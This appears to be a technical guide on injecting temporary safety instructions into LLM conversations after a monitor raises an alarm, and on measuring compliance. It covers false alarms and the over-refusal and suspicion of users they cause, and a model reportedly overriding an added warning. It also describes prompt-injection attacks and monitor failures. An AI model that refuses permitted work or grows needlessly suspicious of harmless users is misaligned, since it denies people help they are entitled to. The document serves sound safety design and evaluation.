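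The "instructions" field suits a temporary alarm because the operator's software can fill it while the alarm lasts and then leave it empty, without changing any earlier message. The software has to send the text with every request during the alarm, including those that return tool results. OpenAI charges the full input price for the text each time, even if it is identical, but this cost is small for a 200-token instruction. OpenAI advises developers to move standing instructions from this field to a developer message at the beginning, where the cache can reuse them.

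OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* also warns against editing the conversation history, for example by changing an earlier developer message, because the interface then drops the model's saved reasoning. The answers may get worse, and the model may use more tokens repeating work it had already done. OpenAI and Anthropic thus have much the same rule, which is to add to a conversation and never rewrite it.

Google's design gives the operator fewer choices. In the *Interactions API*, written for Gemini 3.5 and earlier models, Google's servers can store the conversation, but the system instruction applies to only one exchange, so the developer has to send it again each time. An operator can therefore change the instruction for the fifth answer and restore the old one for the eighth without any special feature. The stored history contains user input, the model's thoughts and output, and tool calls with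 their results, but it has no entry type for operator messages. If the system instruction comes at the front of the stream, as it usually does, changing it also prevents reuse of the cached history. The alternative is to put tagged text in the user's input, but a user can forge that text.

### How long the instruction stays

An instruction that lasts for one turn puts the least burden on a harmless user. It works if the monitor can flag the conversation again whenever the risk continues. A monitor that reads only the latest message would probably miss the risk in "just do the version we talked about", and the model would then answer without the instruction.

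Keeping the instruction until the monitor ends the alarm closes this gap, as long as the monitor takes earlier messages into account. This seems the best default for distress. Keeping it for the rest of the conversation is the simplest option to build and suits dangers that don't fade, such as a user searching for a stranger's address. After the first request, the instruction's 200 tokens cost only as much per turn as 5 to 20 full-price tokens, so price is no reason to remove them.

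The drawback is that a conversation in a chat app can last a long time. If a user sets off a false alarm in March and reopens the same chat in May, the model's context will still include a note about possible distress. If a user who really is dangerous adds fifty messages after the instruction, the model may give the instruction less weight. An operator who wants a lasting restriction should repeat the instruction from time to time.

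Suppose the secretary's alarm starts at turn 5 and ends at turn 8. This happens if the operator multiplies the highest score by 0.7 each turn and ends the alarm when the result falls below 0.4. The software adds a copy of the instruction, *i*, after the fifth, sixth and seventh user messages, and each copy lasts one turn. The table leaves out the system prompt and the first four exchanges, which never change, and shows expired copies in brackets.

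| Turn | What the software sends | What the model receives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | *u*₅, *i* | *u*₅, *i* |
| 6 | *u*₅, (*i*), *a*₅, *u*₆, *i* | *u*₅, *a*₅, *u*₆, *i* |
| 7 | *u*₅, (*i*), *a*₅, *u*₆, (*i*), *a*₆, *u*₇, *i* | *u*₅, *a*₅, *u*₆, *a*₆, *u*₇, *i* |
| 8 | *u*₅, (*i*), *a*₅, *u*₆, (*i*), *a*₆, *u*₇, (*i*), *a*₇, *u*₈ | *u*₅, *a*₅, *u*₆, *a*₆, *u*₇, *a*₇, *u*₈ |

The software withdraws the instruction at turn 8 by not adding another copy. It never edits or deletes anything, so the cache keeps working and Claude's reasoning stays valid. The three copies use about 600 token-equivalents in total.

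The operator could instead add one lasting instruction at turn 5 and an end notice, *e*, at turn 8. The model would then receive

*u*₅, *i*, *a*₅, *u*₆, *a*₆, *u*₇, *a*₇, *u*₈, *e*

The notice might read: "The safety check that began at the fifth message has ended, and the limit on help with bulk email no longer applies." Because the later system message takes precedence, the model should go back to answering normally. But this conflicts with Anthropic's rule for its own apps, under which a genuine reminder never loosens a restriction. An operator who adopts that rule as a defence against forgery has to let instructions expire without a notice.

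### What remains after withdrawal

At turn 8 the model no longer receives the instruction, but it still receives *a*₅, *a*₆ and *a*₇, the three answers it wrote under the restriction. If it declined to help with a mailing script in those answers, it may well decline again or add a warning the user didn't ask for.

The model's reasoning can also carry the restriction into later turns. On the newer Claude models, thinking blocks from earlier turns stay in the input as long as the developer sends them back unchanged. If Claude wrote in its thinking at turn 5 that a safety check had flagged the conversation, that sentence will still be in the input at turn 8, after the instruction has expired.

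This leftover caution is welcome if the alarm was correct, though an operator shouldn't count on it. If the alarm was false, a harmless user keeps getting overly cautious answers. Suppose the monitor flags a nurse's question about overdoses and the model withholds a figure three times. When she asks again after the alarm ends, the conversation history contains three refusals but no instruction that explains them. The model may infer that it refused for good reasons of its own. An end notice works better here because it lets the model attribute the refusals to a check that is now over.

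The software could also delete the cautious answers or replace them with new ones written without the instruction. This would remove the visible cause, but the nurse has already read the originals. If she asks why the assistant refused earlier, the model will have no record of refusing. The operator also loses cached results and any reasoning that came after the changed answers.

A new chat clears the cautious answers along with the instruction. The nurse would have to explain her situation again, but she would get a fresh assessment. A spammer can start a new chat just as easily.

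## Testing whether the model follows the added instruction

An operator has to measure how often its own assistant follows the added instruction, because the rate depends on the model, the wording of the instruction, where the software puts it and what the conversation is about.

### Four copies of one conversation

The operator starts with stored conversations in which the monitor raised an alarm. It cuts each one off at the message that raised the alarm and makes several copies for the model to continue. The copies have the same history, system prompt, tools, model version and settings, and differ only in the text added at the cut. (Using stored conversations also means that the operator never has to withhold a safety instruction from someone who is really in distress.)

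For the user who sounds hopeless and asks for the maximum dose of a painkiller, the copies might be:

| Copy | What the software adds after the alarm |
| --- | --- |
| A | Nothing |
| B | An instruction to leave out doses, which stays in force |
| C | Neutral text of the same length, in the same place |
| D | The same instruction as in B, withdrawn after three answers |

Copy C is useful because adding an instruction makes the input longer as well as changing its content, and either change could affect the answer. In *Dead text or binding clause?*, Zhu (2026) used neutral placeholders like this to measure how much each of a user's rules affected the code a model wrote. In a check on ten rules, replacing a rule with a placeholder and deleting it led to the same verdict only six times, no better than chance. Ten rules is a small sample, but a placeholder takes almost no effort to add.

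Scoring several answers in a row requires more messages from the user. The simplest method is to send all four copies the same scripted messages, in which the user asks again, insists, changes the subject and then returns to the dose. These messages may stop making sense once the answers differ, since a user who has just learned the dose wouldn't ask for it again. A second language model playing the user would respond more naturally, but the copies would then get different questions. A script is therefore better for comparing copies, while a simulated user is better for finding failures the script misses.

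The operator can then calculate:

- the *compliance rate*, here the share of conversations in which the first answer after the alarm does what the instruction asks
- *persistence*, the share in which the model still obeys at a given later turn, while the instruction is in force
- *relapse*, the share of answers after withdrawal in which the model returns to the withdrawn rule.

Poor persistence lets a dangerous answer through, while relapse mostly burdens harmless users with caution that they no longer need.

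These figures mean little unless they are compared with copies A and C. Suppose the model leaves out the dose in 30% of the C copies without any instruction, and in 90% of the B copies. The instruction then accounts for 60 percentage points. If the C figure were 88%, the instruction would be nearly redundant. A similar comparison is needed after the instruction is withdrawn. If 45% of answers in copy D still leave out the dose, against 30% in copy A at the same turn, only the extra 15 points are relapse.

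Zhu uses the pass rate and the effect to decide how to repair a rule. If a rule has some effect but a low pass rate, Zhu's software adds a short example of how to follow it or writes the opening of the model's answer. If a rule has a low pass rate and no effect, the software repeats it at the end of the input or rewords it as a direct command.

### How many conversations to test

For a compliance rate *p* measured on *n* conversations, the usual 95% margin of error is

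1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

With 500 conversations and a rate of 90%, this gives 1.96 × √(0.09 / 500) ≈ 0.026, or about 2.6 percentage points, so the true rate probably lies between 87.4% and 92.6%. In the earlier comparison, which used a compliance rate of 90%, blocking was worthwhile only if a dangerous answer did at least about 105 times as much harm as an unnecessary block. That ratio would be about 83 at a compliance rate of 87.4% and about 142 at 92.6%.

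Each of the 500 cases has to come from a different conversation, because answers in the same conversation tend to succeed or fail together. If they always did, taking five answers from each of 100 conversations would give a margin of error of 5.9 points, the same as with one answer from each.

Showing a very high compliance rate takes a larger test. If the model complies in all 500 conversations, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, by the statistical rule of thumb that the upper limit is 3/*n* after *n* conversations with no failures. To show 99.9% compliance, an operator would need about 3,000 conversations with no failures, and one failure would mean testing more.

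Risky conversations are also hard to collect. In the earlier example, only about 9% of alarms were correct, so an operator would have to review nearly 5,800 flagged conversations to find 500 risky ones. Most operators will have to write some of their test cases, preferably in the style of real conversations.

Comparing two wordings of an instruction takes fewer conversations if both are tested on the same ones. Suppose one wording works in 450 of 500 conversations and another in 465, a difference of 3 percentage points. If each wording is tested on a separate set, the margin of error on that difference is about 3.5 points, so the difference could be due to chance. If both are tested on the same set, only the conversations where their results differ matter. If the better wording alone works in 25 and the other alone works in 10, the margin falls to about 2.3 points, which is smaller than the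 difference.

The copies should also go through the model in the same session. Varshney and Yadav (2026) found in *StateWise* that a model's scores moved by a few points between runs even though it always chose the most probable next token. Tiny differences in the hardware's arithmetic had grown during a conversation.

### Scoring the answers

A program can search many answers for mentions of a dose, but it can't easily judge whether the model responded to the user's distress. Operators usually have another language model judge this, and its errors can distort the result.

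*IF-RewardBench* (2026) tested judges on cases where the system prompt conflicts with the user's request. The judges tended to prefer answers that followed the user and broke the system prompt, and most did significantly worse than random guessing. An operator who asks a judge which answer is better may therefore reward the failures the test is meant to find. A narrow question, such as "Does this answer state a dose?", is safer. In *IH-Benchmark*, McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026) gave their judge, GPT-5.6 Terra, a detailed rubric for each kind of rule. Its pass-or-fail verdicts matched human labels on all 300 answers in a validation sample.

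A judge can be biased even when asked a narrow question. In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) asked judges only whether an answer followed a given rule. The judge they chose recognised 98.8% of the answers written to break a rule but only 88.3% of those written to follow it. With such a judge, a true compliance rate of 90% would be measured as about 80%, an error much larger than the 2.6-point margin. The operator should therefore label a few hundred answers by hand and use them to correct for the judge's errors.

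A single pass-or-fail score also doesn't distinguish between kinds of failure. *Hierarchical Alignment* (2026) separately counts answers that follow the system prompt, answers that follow the user, refusals, and hybrids that attempt both. In the painkiller case, a hybrid might give the dose and add a helpline number, which looks caring but violates the instruction. A flat refusal leaves out the dose but doesn't follow the part about helping as usual with everything else. If the operator checked only whether the dose was left out, a model that refused everything would score 100%. The test should therefore include harmless conversations too, especially as Gupta and Tanwisuth found that system prompts mostly change how readily a model refuses.

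### Rules that change partway through

Researchers have run large tests of whether models keep to rules over a long conversation, although these rules usually come from the user.

Canaverde and colleagues published SEQUOR in May 2026. It has 1,400 simulated conversations of 50 turns each, in which a user asks everyday questions and sets rules about form or style. The rules come from real chats, and one of them is that all responses must be snarky. An answer counts as correct only if it satisfies every rule in force. The researchers tested 11 models, of which Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite did best. Accuracy fell between the first turn and the last in every version of the test:

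| How the user sets the rules | Average fall | Fall for the best model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One rule at the start | 26% | More than 11% |
| Three rules at the start | 38% | 25% |
| Up to three rules, added one at a time | 63% | 40% |
| Rules added or replaced at random points | 27% | 9% |

The 63% is better than it looks because the conversation starts with one rule and ends with three. A model that follows each rule 80% of the time will satisfy all three only about half the time.

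In a version of the test that is closer to what happens after an alarm, the user replaced the old rule with a new one every ten turns. Average accuracy returned to its first-turn level each time, even at turn 41, but then tended to fall faster than it had after the first rule. If added instructions behave in the same way, an operator should repeat them every few turns. A design that adds a fresh one-turn copy of the instruction for as long as the alarm lasts already does this.

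*One Battle After Another* (Jia, Shen and colleagues, November 2025) simulates a more demanding user, who switches topics, returns to old ones, and adds, edits or drops rules along the way. The user gives up after three failed answers in a row. In 150 dialogues with each of ten models, GPT-5 did best, satisfying every rule in 66.4% of its answers and lasting 19 turns on average. Gemini 3 Pro did so in 60.8% of its answers, and no other model exceeded 55%.

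After a failed answer, GPT-5 got the next one right only 29% of the time. The stopping rule lowers this figure because every finished dialogue ends with three failures. Still, an operator who detects one lapse shouldn't assume the model will correct itself, and can add the instruction again at the next turn. All ten models date from 2025, and newer ones may recover better.

Varshney and Yadav (October 2026) directly measured whether a model keeps following rules as a conversation goes on, and how often it relapses into following rules that have been withdrawn. Their conversations have four to eight turns and use formatting rules that a program can check, such as a word limit or a ban on commas. They counted relapse only for rules that the model rarely satisfied by accident. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, obeyed 79% of the rules in force overall, but this share fell from 89% at the first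 turn to 65% at the eighth. It relapsed 11% of the time.

Only 27.5% of its conversations had no error of either kind. For an instruction about doses, the share of conversations without a lapse is more informative than the share of correct answers, because one lapse is enough to give the user the dose.

The researchers then trained the model to list, before answering, which rules were in force and which the user had withdrawn. On conversations like those in its training, the list was completely correct 92% of the time, but the model's rate of relapse into following withdrawn rules rose from 11% to 26%. The researchers next paired answers in which the model had relapsed with clean answers to the same message, and trained it to prefer the clean ones. Relapse fell to 4%, and to 9% on a harder test that included unfamiliar kinds of rules, where the untrained model's rate was 13%. The training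 also lowered the model's score on a general test of instruction following from 72.5% to 66.0%.

Asking the model which instructions currently apply is a poor test of whether it will follow them. In StateWise, the model nearly always answered correctly, but a correct answer was little indication of what it would do next.

**Whether to mention a withdrawn rule.** The model in an ordinary chat has no list of current rules, so Varshney and Yadav also tried giving the untrained model one at every turn. Relapse on the harder test was 15% when the list contained only the rules in force, and 38% when it also named the withdrawn rules under a heading telling the model not to follow them. This is evidence against an end notice that names the old restriction, such as "the limit on help with bulk email no longer applies".

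Zhu's results suggest the opposite. In the study, a user asks for extra functions in a program and later withdraws one of the requests. Adding a one-sentence note about the withdrawal reduced relapse, and neutral text in its place did not account for the reduction. The note produced about a third of the improvement that came from rewriting all the current rules as one list. The two studies used different models, tasks and wordings, so an operator who wants an end notice should test one version that names the old restriction and one that only says the check has ended.

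Relapse may also be mainly a weakness of small models. In Zhu's test, Qwen3 8B relapsed 1% of the time when the user had asked for two extra functions and 40% when the user had asked for eight. Two stronger models never relapsed. But Zhu's scripts contain only user messages before a single final answer, so the context never included earlier rule-following answers from the model. The history after an alarm does include such answers, so copy D has to keep them.

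Stronger models can still lose track of the current state when many changes interact. Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Changes*, gave models logs of 2,048 operations, such as parcels moving between slots in a warehouse, and asked for the current state. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18, though both got all 40 right when the current state was written out for them. Simple replacements were much easier, and GPT-5 gave the latest value in all 36 tests in which one item had changed 256 times. A strong model should therefore easily handle one alarm and one withdrawal. An operator whose software sends many overlapping notices would do better to write out the current state in full from time to time.

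The conversational tests above don't measure whether the model follows a rule that the user opposes. In those tests, the user both sets the rule and changes it, and someone who asks for snarky answers presumably wants them. After an alarm, the operator sets the rule, and the user may spend many messages trying to get around it. The rules in these tests also concern the form of the answers, while an added safety instruction concerns their content, which the model's training may already influence.

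These differences could raise or lower the compliance rate. A system message has more authority than a user's request, and safety training may make the model more likely to accept a restriction. But the user is pushing against the rule, and the model may have already helped several times in the conversation. The tests are better evidence of how compliance changes over time than of how high it will be.

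### When the operator and the user disagree

Models give priority to the operator because developers train them on a ranking of message types called the *instruction hierarchy*. Wallace and colleagues introduced it in 2024, with system messages first, user messages second and tool results last. OpenAI later added a developer role between system and user. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, a paper from OpenAI, define the ranking as a procedure. Let *B*ᵢ₋₁ be the set of answers that satisfy the higher-ranked instructions, and *C*ᵢ the set that the next role would accept. Then

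*B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ ∩ *C*ᵢ if at least one answer is in both sets

*B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ otherwise

The model follows a lower-ranked instruction if it can do so without breaking a higher-ranked one, and otherwise ignores it. Suppose the operator tells the model to leave out doses, and the user asks for the maximum dose in under 50 words. The model can't do both, so it follows the operator. Taken literally, this rule would make the model ignore the word limit as well as the request for the dose. A sensible model treats them as separate requests and gives a short answer without the dose.

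The procedure ranks messages by role, regardless of when they appear. A system message at turn 5 should therefore take priority over user messages just as reliably as one at the start. But a model learns the ranking from examples, and if those examples have system messages only at the start, it might not learn that the ranking also applies to later ones.

The OpenAI researchers also show how much training can help. They trained GPT-5 Mini on simple tasks with a rule in a higher-ranked message, while another model searched for lower-ranked messages that would make it break the rule. A program checked each answer. After training, the share of correct answers on a separate test of conflicts between system and user messages rose from 84% to 95%. With a safety policy in the system prompt, unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7%. Of these results, this one is the closest to a test of an added safety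 instruction.

Such training can teach a model to refuse whenever a request looks forbidden, so the researchers included harmless requests that resembled forbidden ones. On a similar outside test, the new model handled 90% of harmless requests correctly, compared with 91% before. Users liked the new model slightly less, with a preference score of 0.40, down from 0.46.

McCauley and colleagues at the security company HiddenLayer tested 32 model configurations on 499 conflicts in which a user asks for something the system prompt forbids, such as a topic, a word or the use of a tool. On average, the models followed the system prompt 84.6% of the time. They succeeded 96.6% of the time on requests that didn't conflict with the system prompt, so most of the failures come from the conflict rather than the difficulty of the task.

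For part of the test, the researchers used both a plain rule and a hardened version with clauses against attempts to override it. These are the compliance rates for some of the models:

| Model | All conflicts | Plain rule | Hardened rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 98.4% | 100.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1% | 91.9% | 98.8% |
| Grok 4.20 | 92.7% | 96.4% | 96.1% |
| GLM 5 | 86.3% | 80.1% | 99.1% |
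| DeepSeek V3.1 | 71.1% | 70.1% | 88.6% |
| Qwen3 235B | 60.4% | 33.1% | 70.6% |
| Average of all 32 | 84.6% | 78.3% | 93.2% |

Hardening helped most models, and GLM 5's failure rate fell from one in five to about one in a hundred. A third version also prescribed the exact refusal, and the average fell back to 85.0%. Part of that drop comes from stricter scoring, since the model had to give the prescribed refusal as well as keep the rule. The drop is still a reason to avoid putting many requirements in an added instruction.

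Compliance also depended on the kind of rule. Models stayed within permitted topics 93.8% of the time. They obeyed a ban on one named tool 89.5% of the time, but a ban on all tools only 53.2% of the time. An instruction that rules out one specific thing, such as stating a dose, may be easier to follow than a broad one.

Every conflict in this benchmark has a single user message, and the rule is present from the start. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 are also several releases behind the models of December 2026, which probably do better. The table is therefore most useful for showing how much models differ. With a plain rule, one model failed fewer than 2 times in 100 and another failed 67 times in 100.

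*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) tested eight models on conflicts between system and user instructions about format, wording and style. Some models favoured the system message, some favoured the user, and others hardly distinguished between the two. Within the Gemma 4 family, larger models gave more weight to the system role. Llama 3.1 8B usually sided with the user, though its activations contained a readable signal of which instruction it would follow. When the researchers shifted those activations towards following the system message, the share of answers that did so rose from 13% to 53%.

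An operator with a small open model should therefore add a fifth copy to the test, with the same instruction in the user's message. If the instruction works equally well there, the system label adds nothing for that model. Explaining the ranking in the prompt is unlikely to help much. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) summarizes earlier work in which one benchmark showed little benefit and another showed that models responded more to social signs of authority than to the intended ranking.

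### Genuine instructions that resemble attacks

A model that follows genuine instructions from its operator also has to resist fake ones. In a *prompt injection* attack, someone hides text in a web page, email or document, hoping that an assistant will read it through a tool and obey. The attacker often claims authority, interrupts the task and tells the model to do something different, much as an operator does when adding a genuine safety instruction partway through a task.

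Anthropic warns that Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 may ignore a system message that comes directly after a tool result. The models are trained to resist prompt injection through tool results, and as a side effect they may treat the message as untrusted text. Anthropic gives no figure for how often this happens.

Its main workaround is for messages the user types while Claude is using a tool. On most models, the developer can pass these on in a system message. On Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, they should go at the end of the user message that carries the tool result. Notices from the operator's own software, such as reminders, still belong in a separate system message after that user message. A safety instruction is one of these notices, so the workaround leaves it close to the position where these models may ignore it.

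Training can make a model better at telling genuine instructions from false ones, or it can just make the model more suspicious. A more suspicious model resists more attacks but also ignores operators more often. Gupta and Tanwisuth described a similar problem for refusals. In principle, the model can tell the two kinds of instruction apart, because a genuine system message has its own role marker, which text inside a tool result lacks. The behaviour of Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 suggests they have partly learned to go by position instead.

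The trade-off may be avoidable. McCauley and colleagues also tested whether models resist instructions hidden in tool results. Across the 32 configurations, those that resisted more of these instructions also tended to put the system prompt above the user, with a correlation of 0.83. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every hidden instruction and followed the system prompt in 93.1% of the other conflicts. Grok 4.20 followed the system prompt about as often but resisted only 61.2% of the hidden instructions. Neither part of the benchmark puts a genuine system message right after a tool result, so a model could do well on both and still have the weakness Anthropic describes.

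An operator whose assistant uses tools should therefore measure compliance separately for instructions that follow a user message and instructions that follow a tool result. If compliance is lower after tool results, the software can add the instruction right after the user's message, before Claude calls any tool, and keep it in force, because a one-turn instruction would expire when the tool result arrived. This fails only when the tool result itself triggers the alarm, for example when a monitor finds something dangerous in a document Claude has just opened. It is then too late to add the instruction before the tool result, so the operator may need to withhold the answer or use a model without this weakness.

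## What happens when the monitor is wrong

An alarm can be right or false, and the model can follow the added instruction or override it. Suppose the instruction says to leave out doses because the user may be in distress. The four combinations then look like this to the user:

| | The model follows the instruction | The model overrides it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Right alarm** | A user in distress gets no dose, and the reply turns to how they are feeling | The user gets the dose in an ordinary answer, as if there had been no alarm |
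| **False alarm** | A nurse gets a cautious answer without the figure she needs, and perhaps an offer of support she didn't ask for | The nurse gets an ordinary answer and never learns about the alarm |

An override produces an ordinary answer whether the alarm was correct or false. The user has no reason to complain in either case, so an operator who relies on complaints can't tell a useful override from a dangerous one.

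In the earlier example of a million conversations, the monitor raised 950 correct alarms and 9,990 false ones. Suppose the model overrides 80% of the false alarms and 10% of the correct ones. Then 7,992 harmless conversations get a normal answer, and 95 risky ones lose their protection. These overrides are worthwhile if one dangerous answer does less than about 84 times as much harm as one needlessly cautious answer.

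Letting the model override alarms helps only if it can tell false alarms from correct ones. If it instead overrides half of the false alarms and half of the correct ones, 4,995 harmless users get a normal answer and 475 correct alarms have no effect. The ratio of false to correct alarms is about 10.5 to one, both among the overridden alarms and among all alarms, so the operator could have got the same result by switching off half the alarms at random.

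A model that sees the whole conversation has an advantage over a monitor that reads only the latest message. The advantage is smaller when the monitor also reads the whole conversation. False alarms are also hard to recognize, because the harmless conversations that trigger the monitor are the ones that look most like risky ones. A model that is good at separating safe from unsafe requests in general will probably do worse on these.

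### What an unwarranted instruction does

Refusals are the easiest effect to measure. Without added text, recent models rarely refuse harmless questions, even about sensitive subjects. Anthropic tested its Claude 4.5 models without a system prompt on harmless single messages about topics such as suicide prevention research. Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 each refused 0.075% of these messages, and Haiku 4.5 refused none.

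Safety text can make a model refuse more harmless questions. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* that a safety prompt raised refusals of harmless but sensitive questions from 2.3% to 13.3% for GPT-5.2, and from 4.7% to 11.7% for GPT-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. If all 9,990 false alarms in the example came from questions like these, an increase of 11 percentage points, as with GPT-5.2, would cause about 1,100 extra refusals.

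The size of the effect depends on the model and the wording. Gupta and Tanwisuth measured a shift of only about three percentage points. *Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) describes prompts that vary the weight on safety relative to helpfulness. More weight on safety made unnecessary refusals more common, though even the strongest version didn't make the models refuse everything.

Some evidence also suggests that a well-designed prompt can avoid much of this problem. *PsychoSafe* (2026) presents a prompt for Qwen 3.5 27B that treats a refusal as a supportive conversation, using methods from psychological interventions. A language model rated the refusals 28.1% better than those from a generic prompt, and the model's performance on other tasks held up. These results don't by themselves show how the prompt affects answers to harmless questions about suicide, which are the kind most likely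 to cause a false alarm. When the researchers trained the same model on supportive refusals instead, it referred users to outside help almost every time, but its answers became less relevant to what the users had written.

A false alarm can also make an answer worse without causing a refusal. Gupta and Tanwisuth sorted about 2.4 million answers into six kinds. Prompts that stressed clarification raised the share of answers that asked the user for more information from 32.3% to 47.4%, while prompts that stressed refusal raised the share of refusals only from 15.5% to 20.8%. The assistant may therefore ask the nurse why she wants to know instead of answering her. These figures cover safe and unsafe requests together. The labels are rough, since a human rater agreed with the automatic ones on only 72 of 105 answers, and most of the disagreements concerned answers that gave limited, safe help.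 Such changes are harder to count than refusals and may be more common.

In all these tests, the safety text was in place from the start, so text added later may have a weaker or stronger effect.

**Suspicion of the user.** An instruction can change how the model interprets everything the user writes afterwards. If the model is told that the user may be seeking harmful information, a nurse's statement that she works on a hospital ward becomes a claim that an abuser would also make. Her messages look more like pressure as she explains herself further. In a passage about weapons in its prompt for Opus 5, Anthropic tells Claude that an emotional appeal should not reverse a correct refusal. This is good advice if the refusal was correct, but the model has to judge that from the same conversation in which it was warned about the user.

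An instruction that describes the content to withhold carries less of this risk than one that describes the user. For example, "Leave out doses" gives the model no reason to doubt that the user is a nurse.

After a false alarm, the cautious answers stay in the conversation history even once the added instruction is removed, and they may affect later answers. Anthropic has tested how well Claude recovers from a bad start by having newer models continue real conversations that began with older ones. In conversations about mental health struggles or self-harm, which the older models had sometimes handled badly, Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 73%, and the older Opus 4.1 36%. Anthropic attributes the difficulty to the model's tendency to stay consistent with what it takes to be its own earlier answers.

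The models corrected course much less often when the problem was flattery. Opus 4.5 did so 10% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 16.5% and Haiku 4.5 37%. Anthropic had not selected these conversations for bad answers, so some may have needed little correction. In both tests, the earlier answers had mostly been too permissive or too agreeable. Anthropic does not report the reverse test, in which the earlier answers are too suspicious and the model has to relax. The flattery result suggests that a model that is good at recognising a crisis late in a conversation can still be poor at changing an established tone.

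A standing rule can prolong the effect further. Under the child safety rules in the Opus 5 prompt, once Claude has refused a request on child safety grounds, it must treat every later request in the conversation with extreme caution. If a false alarm led Claude to refuse a parent's question about a child's rash, the parent's next questions would fall under the rule even if the added instruction had expired. An operator may well accept this extra caution for so serious a harm, but it has to count it among the effects of a false alarm.

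The simplest way to limit how long a false alarm affects a conversation is to make alarms expire. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Ash, a mental-health chatbot from Slingshot AI, a confirmed alarm puts the model's answers under closer monitoring for at most five turns.

### The complaints about Claude's long-conversation reminder

The best-known complaints about added instructions concern the long-conversation reminder in the Claude apps, which users objected to in 2025. The reminder was triggered by conversation length rather than by a risk classifier. Fitzgerald complained that it appeared regardless of the topic, the user's expertise or how well the work was going. It was not a false alarm in the strict sense, because it followed its length rule, but the effect on users was much the same, since most people in long conversations presumably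 have none of the problems the text describes.

Anthropic did not publish the text, but users could read it in Claude's visible reasoning, and Fitzgerald quotes several passages. Claude could never begin by calling an idea good, great or fascinating. It had to evaluate theories critically instead of agreeing automatically, and give honest feedback even when the person hoped for something else. If it noticed signs of mania, psychosis or detachment from reality, it had to avoid reinforcing the person's beliefs. Longer copies that users posted also included rules about emojis and role-play.

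Most of these rules are sensible by themselves, and the one about psychosis applies only if Claude notices signs of it. The problem was probably the timing. After a user had exchanged a hundred friendly messages with Claude about a theory, Claude suddenly became colder and more critical, though nothing in the conversation had changed. The text also raised the possibility of mental illness just before Claude answered someone with an unusual idea.

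In the typical case Fitzgerald describes, the work goes well, the reminder appears, Claude turns critical and distant, and the user discovers why. The conversation then becomes a discussion of the reminder. One user quoted in the essay said this had happened in every recent conversation that grew long enough.

Codependent AI, a project for people who have relationships with AI personas, published another account in April 2026. According to the account, one night in September 2025, Claude dropped the persona while the user was in a vulnerable state, described her attachment to it as a possible delusion and suggested professional help. The next morning she calmly explained the arrangement, and Claude resumed the role. A month later, Claude reportedly received a different warning to treat her as possibly malicious and rejected it because it did not fit the rest of the conversation.

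These user reports are weak evidence about causes. Fitzgerald's essay is an opinion piece with no counts, and the Codependent AI post is partly written in the persona's voice. We can't tell from either how Claude would have answered without the reminder. Codependent AI also claims that particular words trigger the reminder, which nobody has verified.

Some of the interventions may not have been mistakes. Some concern might have been appropriate for someone in distress in the middle of the night, with a strong attachment to an AI persona. The September episode and the October override could each belong in either row of the table of four combinations. A user's objection is evidence that an intervention had a downside, but it doesn't show whether the alarm was false.

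Fitzgerald's main remedy is to make safety mechanisms invisible. This would have spared users from reading that Claude should watch them for symptoms, but Claude's manner would still have changed, without explanation. Fitzgerald also asks for clear information about what changes, explicit consent and a way to opt out, all of which require telling users that the mechanism exists.

Anthropic's current wording addresses the content of the complaint more than its visibility. The Opus 5 prompt lets Claude judge whether the reminder is relevant, so Claude may ignore it in a harmless conversation about a theory. The standing prompt now includes a counterpart to the passage about mania and psychosis, with an added sentence saying that reasonable disagreement with Claude is not detachment from reality. Because this text is present from the first turn, there is less reason for an abrupt change later,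 but it also applies to users whose conversations would never have been long enough for the reminder. Anthropic has not published a measurement of whether either change reduced unwanted suspicion.

Users have continued to report unwanted concern and criticism from Claude, and the cause is not known. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Claude is telling users to go to sleep mid-session*, found that Claude had told hundreds of Reddit users to go to bed, and apparently nobody at Anthropic fully understood why. In July, a writer for Android Authority found Claude increasingly pushy and preachy. A reminder, training or the standing prompt could produce such behaviour. The experiment with Opus 4.7 showed that Claude's own mention of a reminder is not enough to identify the cause. An operator is better placed than its users to investigate, because it can check its logs to see which conversations had an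 added instruction.

### When no alarm comes

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledges that ChatGPT had let through some content that it should have blocked. OpenAI says this usually happened because "the classifier underestimates the severity of what it's seeing", and that it was adjusting the thresholds. OpenAI does not give the number of cases. These classifiers were used to block answers, but a monitor that triggers an added instruction can fail in the same way. Lowering the threshold helps only with conversations that score just below the old one. If the classifier gives a desperate message a score of 0.1, a threshold low enough to catch it would also produce many false alarms.

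When no instruction is added, the model's training and standing system prompt still protect the user. The standing prompt may include rules such as Opus 5's rule about medications after signs of distress. On single messages that showed clear risk, the three Claude 4.5 models responded appropriately 98.6% to 99.3% of the time without a system prompt. In longer conversations, Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 86% of the time and Sonnet 4.5 did so 78% of the time, on a stricter test that also counted overbearing answers as failures. Newer models probably do better.

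Trained safety can weaken over many messages, so if the classifier misses a risk late in a conversation, the user is protected only by the model's training when that training is least reliable. In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but after many messages give an answer that its training should have prevented. This weakening is also the best argument for a reminder triggered by length, whatever one thinks of Anthropic's wording.

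Stamatis and colleagues measured how often, in real use, the model compensates when the classifier misses a risk. They examined 20,000 conversations with Ash, half from September 2025 and half from December. Ash's two layers of protection are a model trained on psychotherapy data and a separate classifier that checks the user's messages for signs of suicide or self-injury. A language model judged each conversation four times, and psychologists reviewed the conversations that it flagged but the classifier did not.

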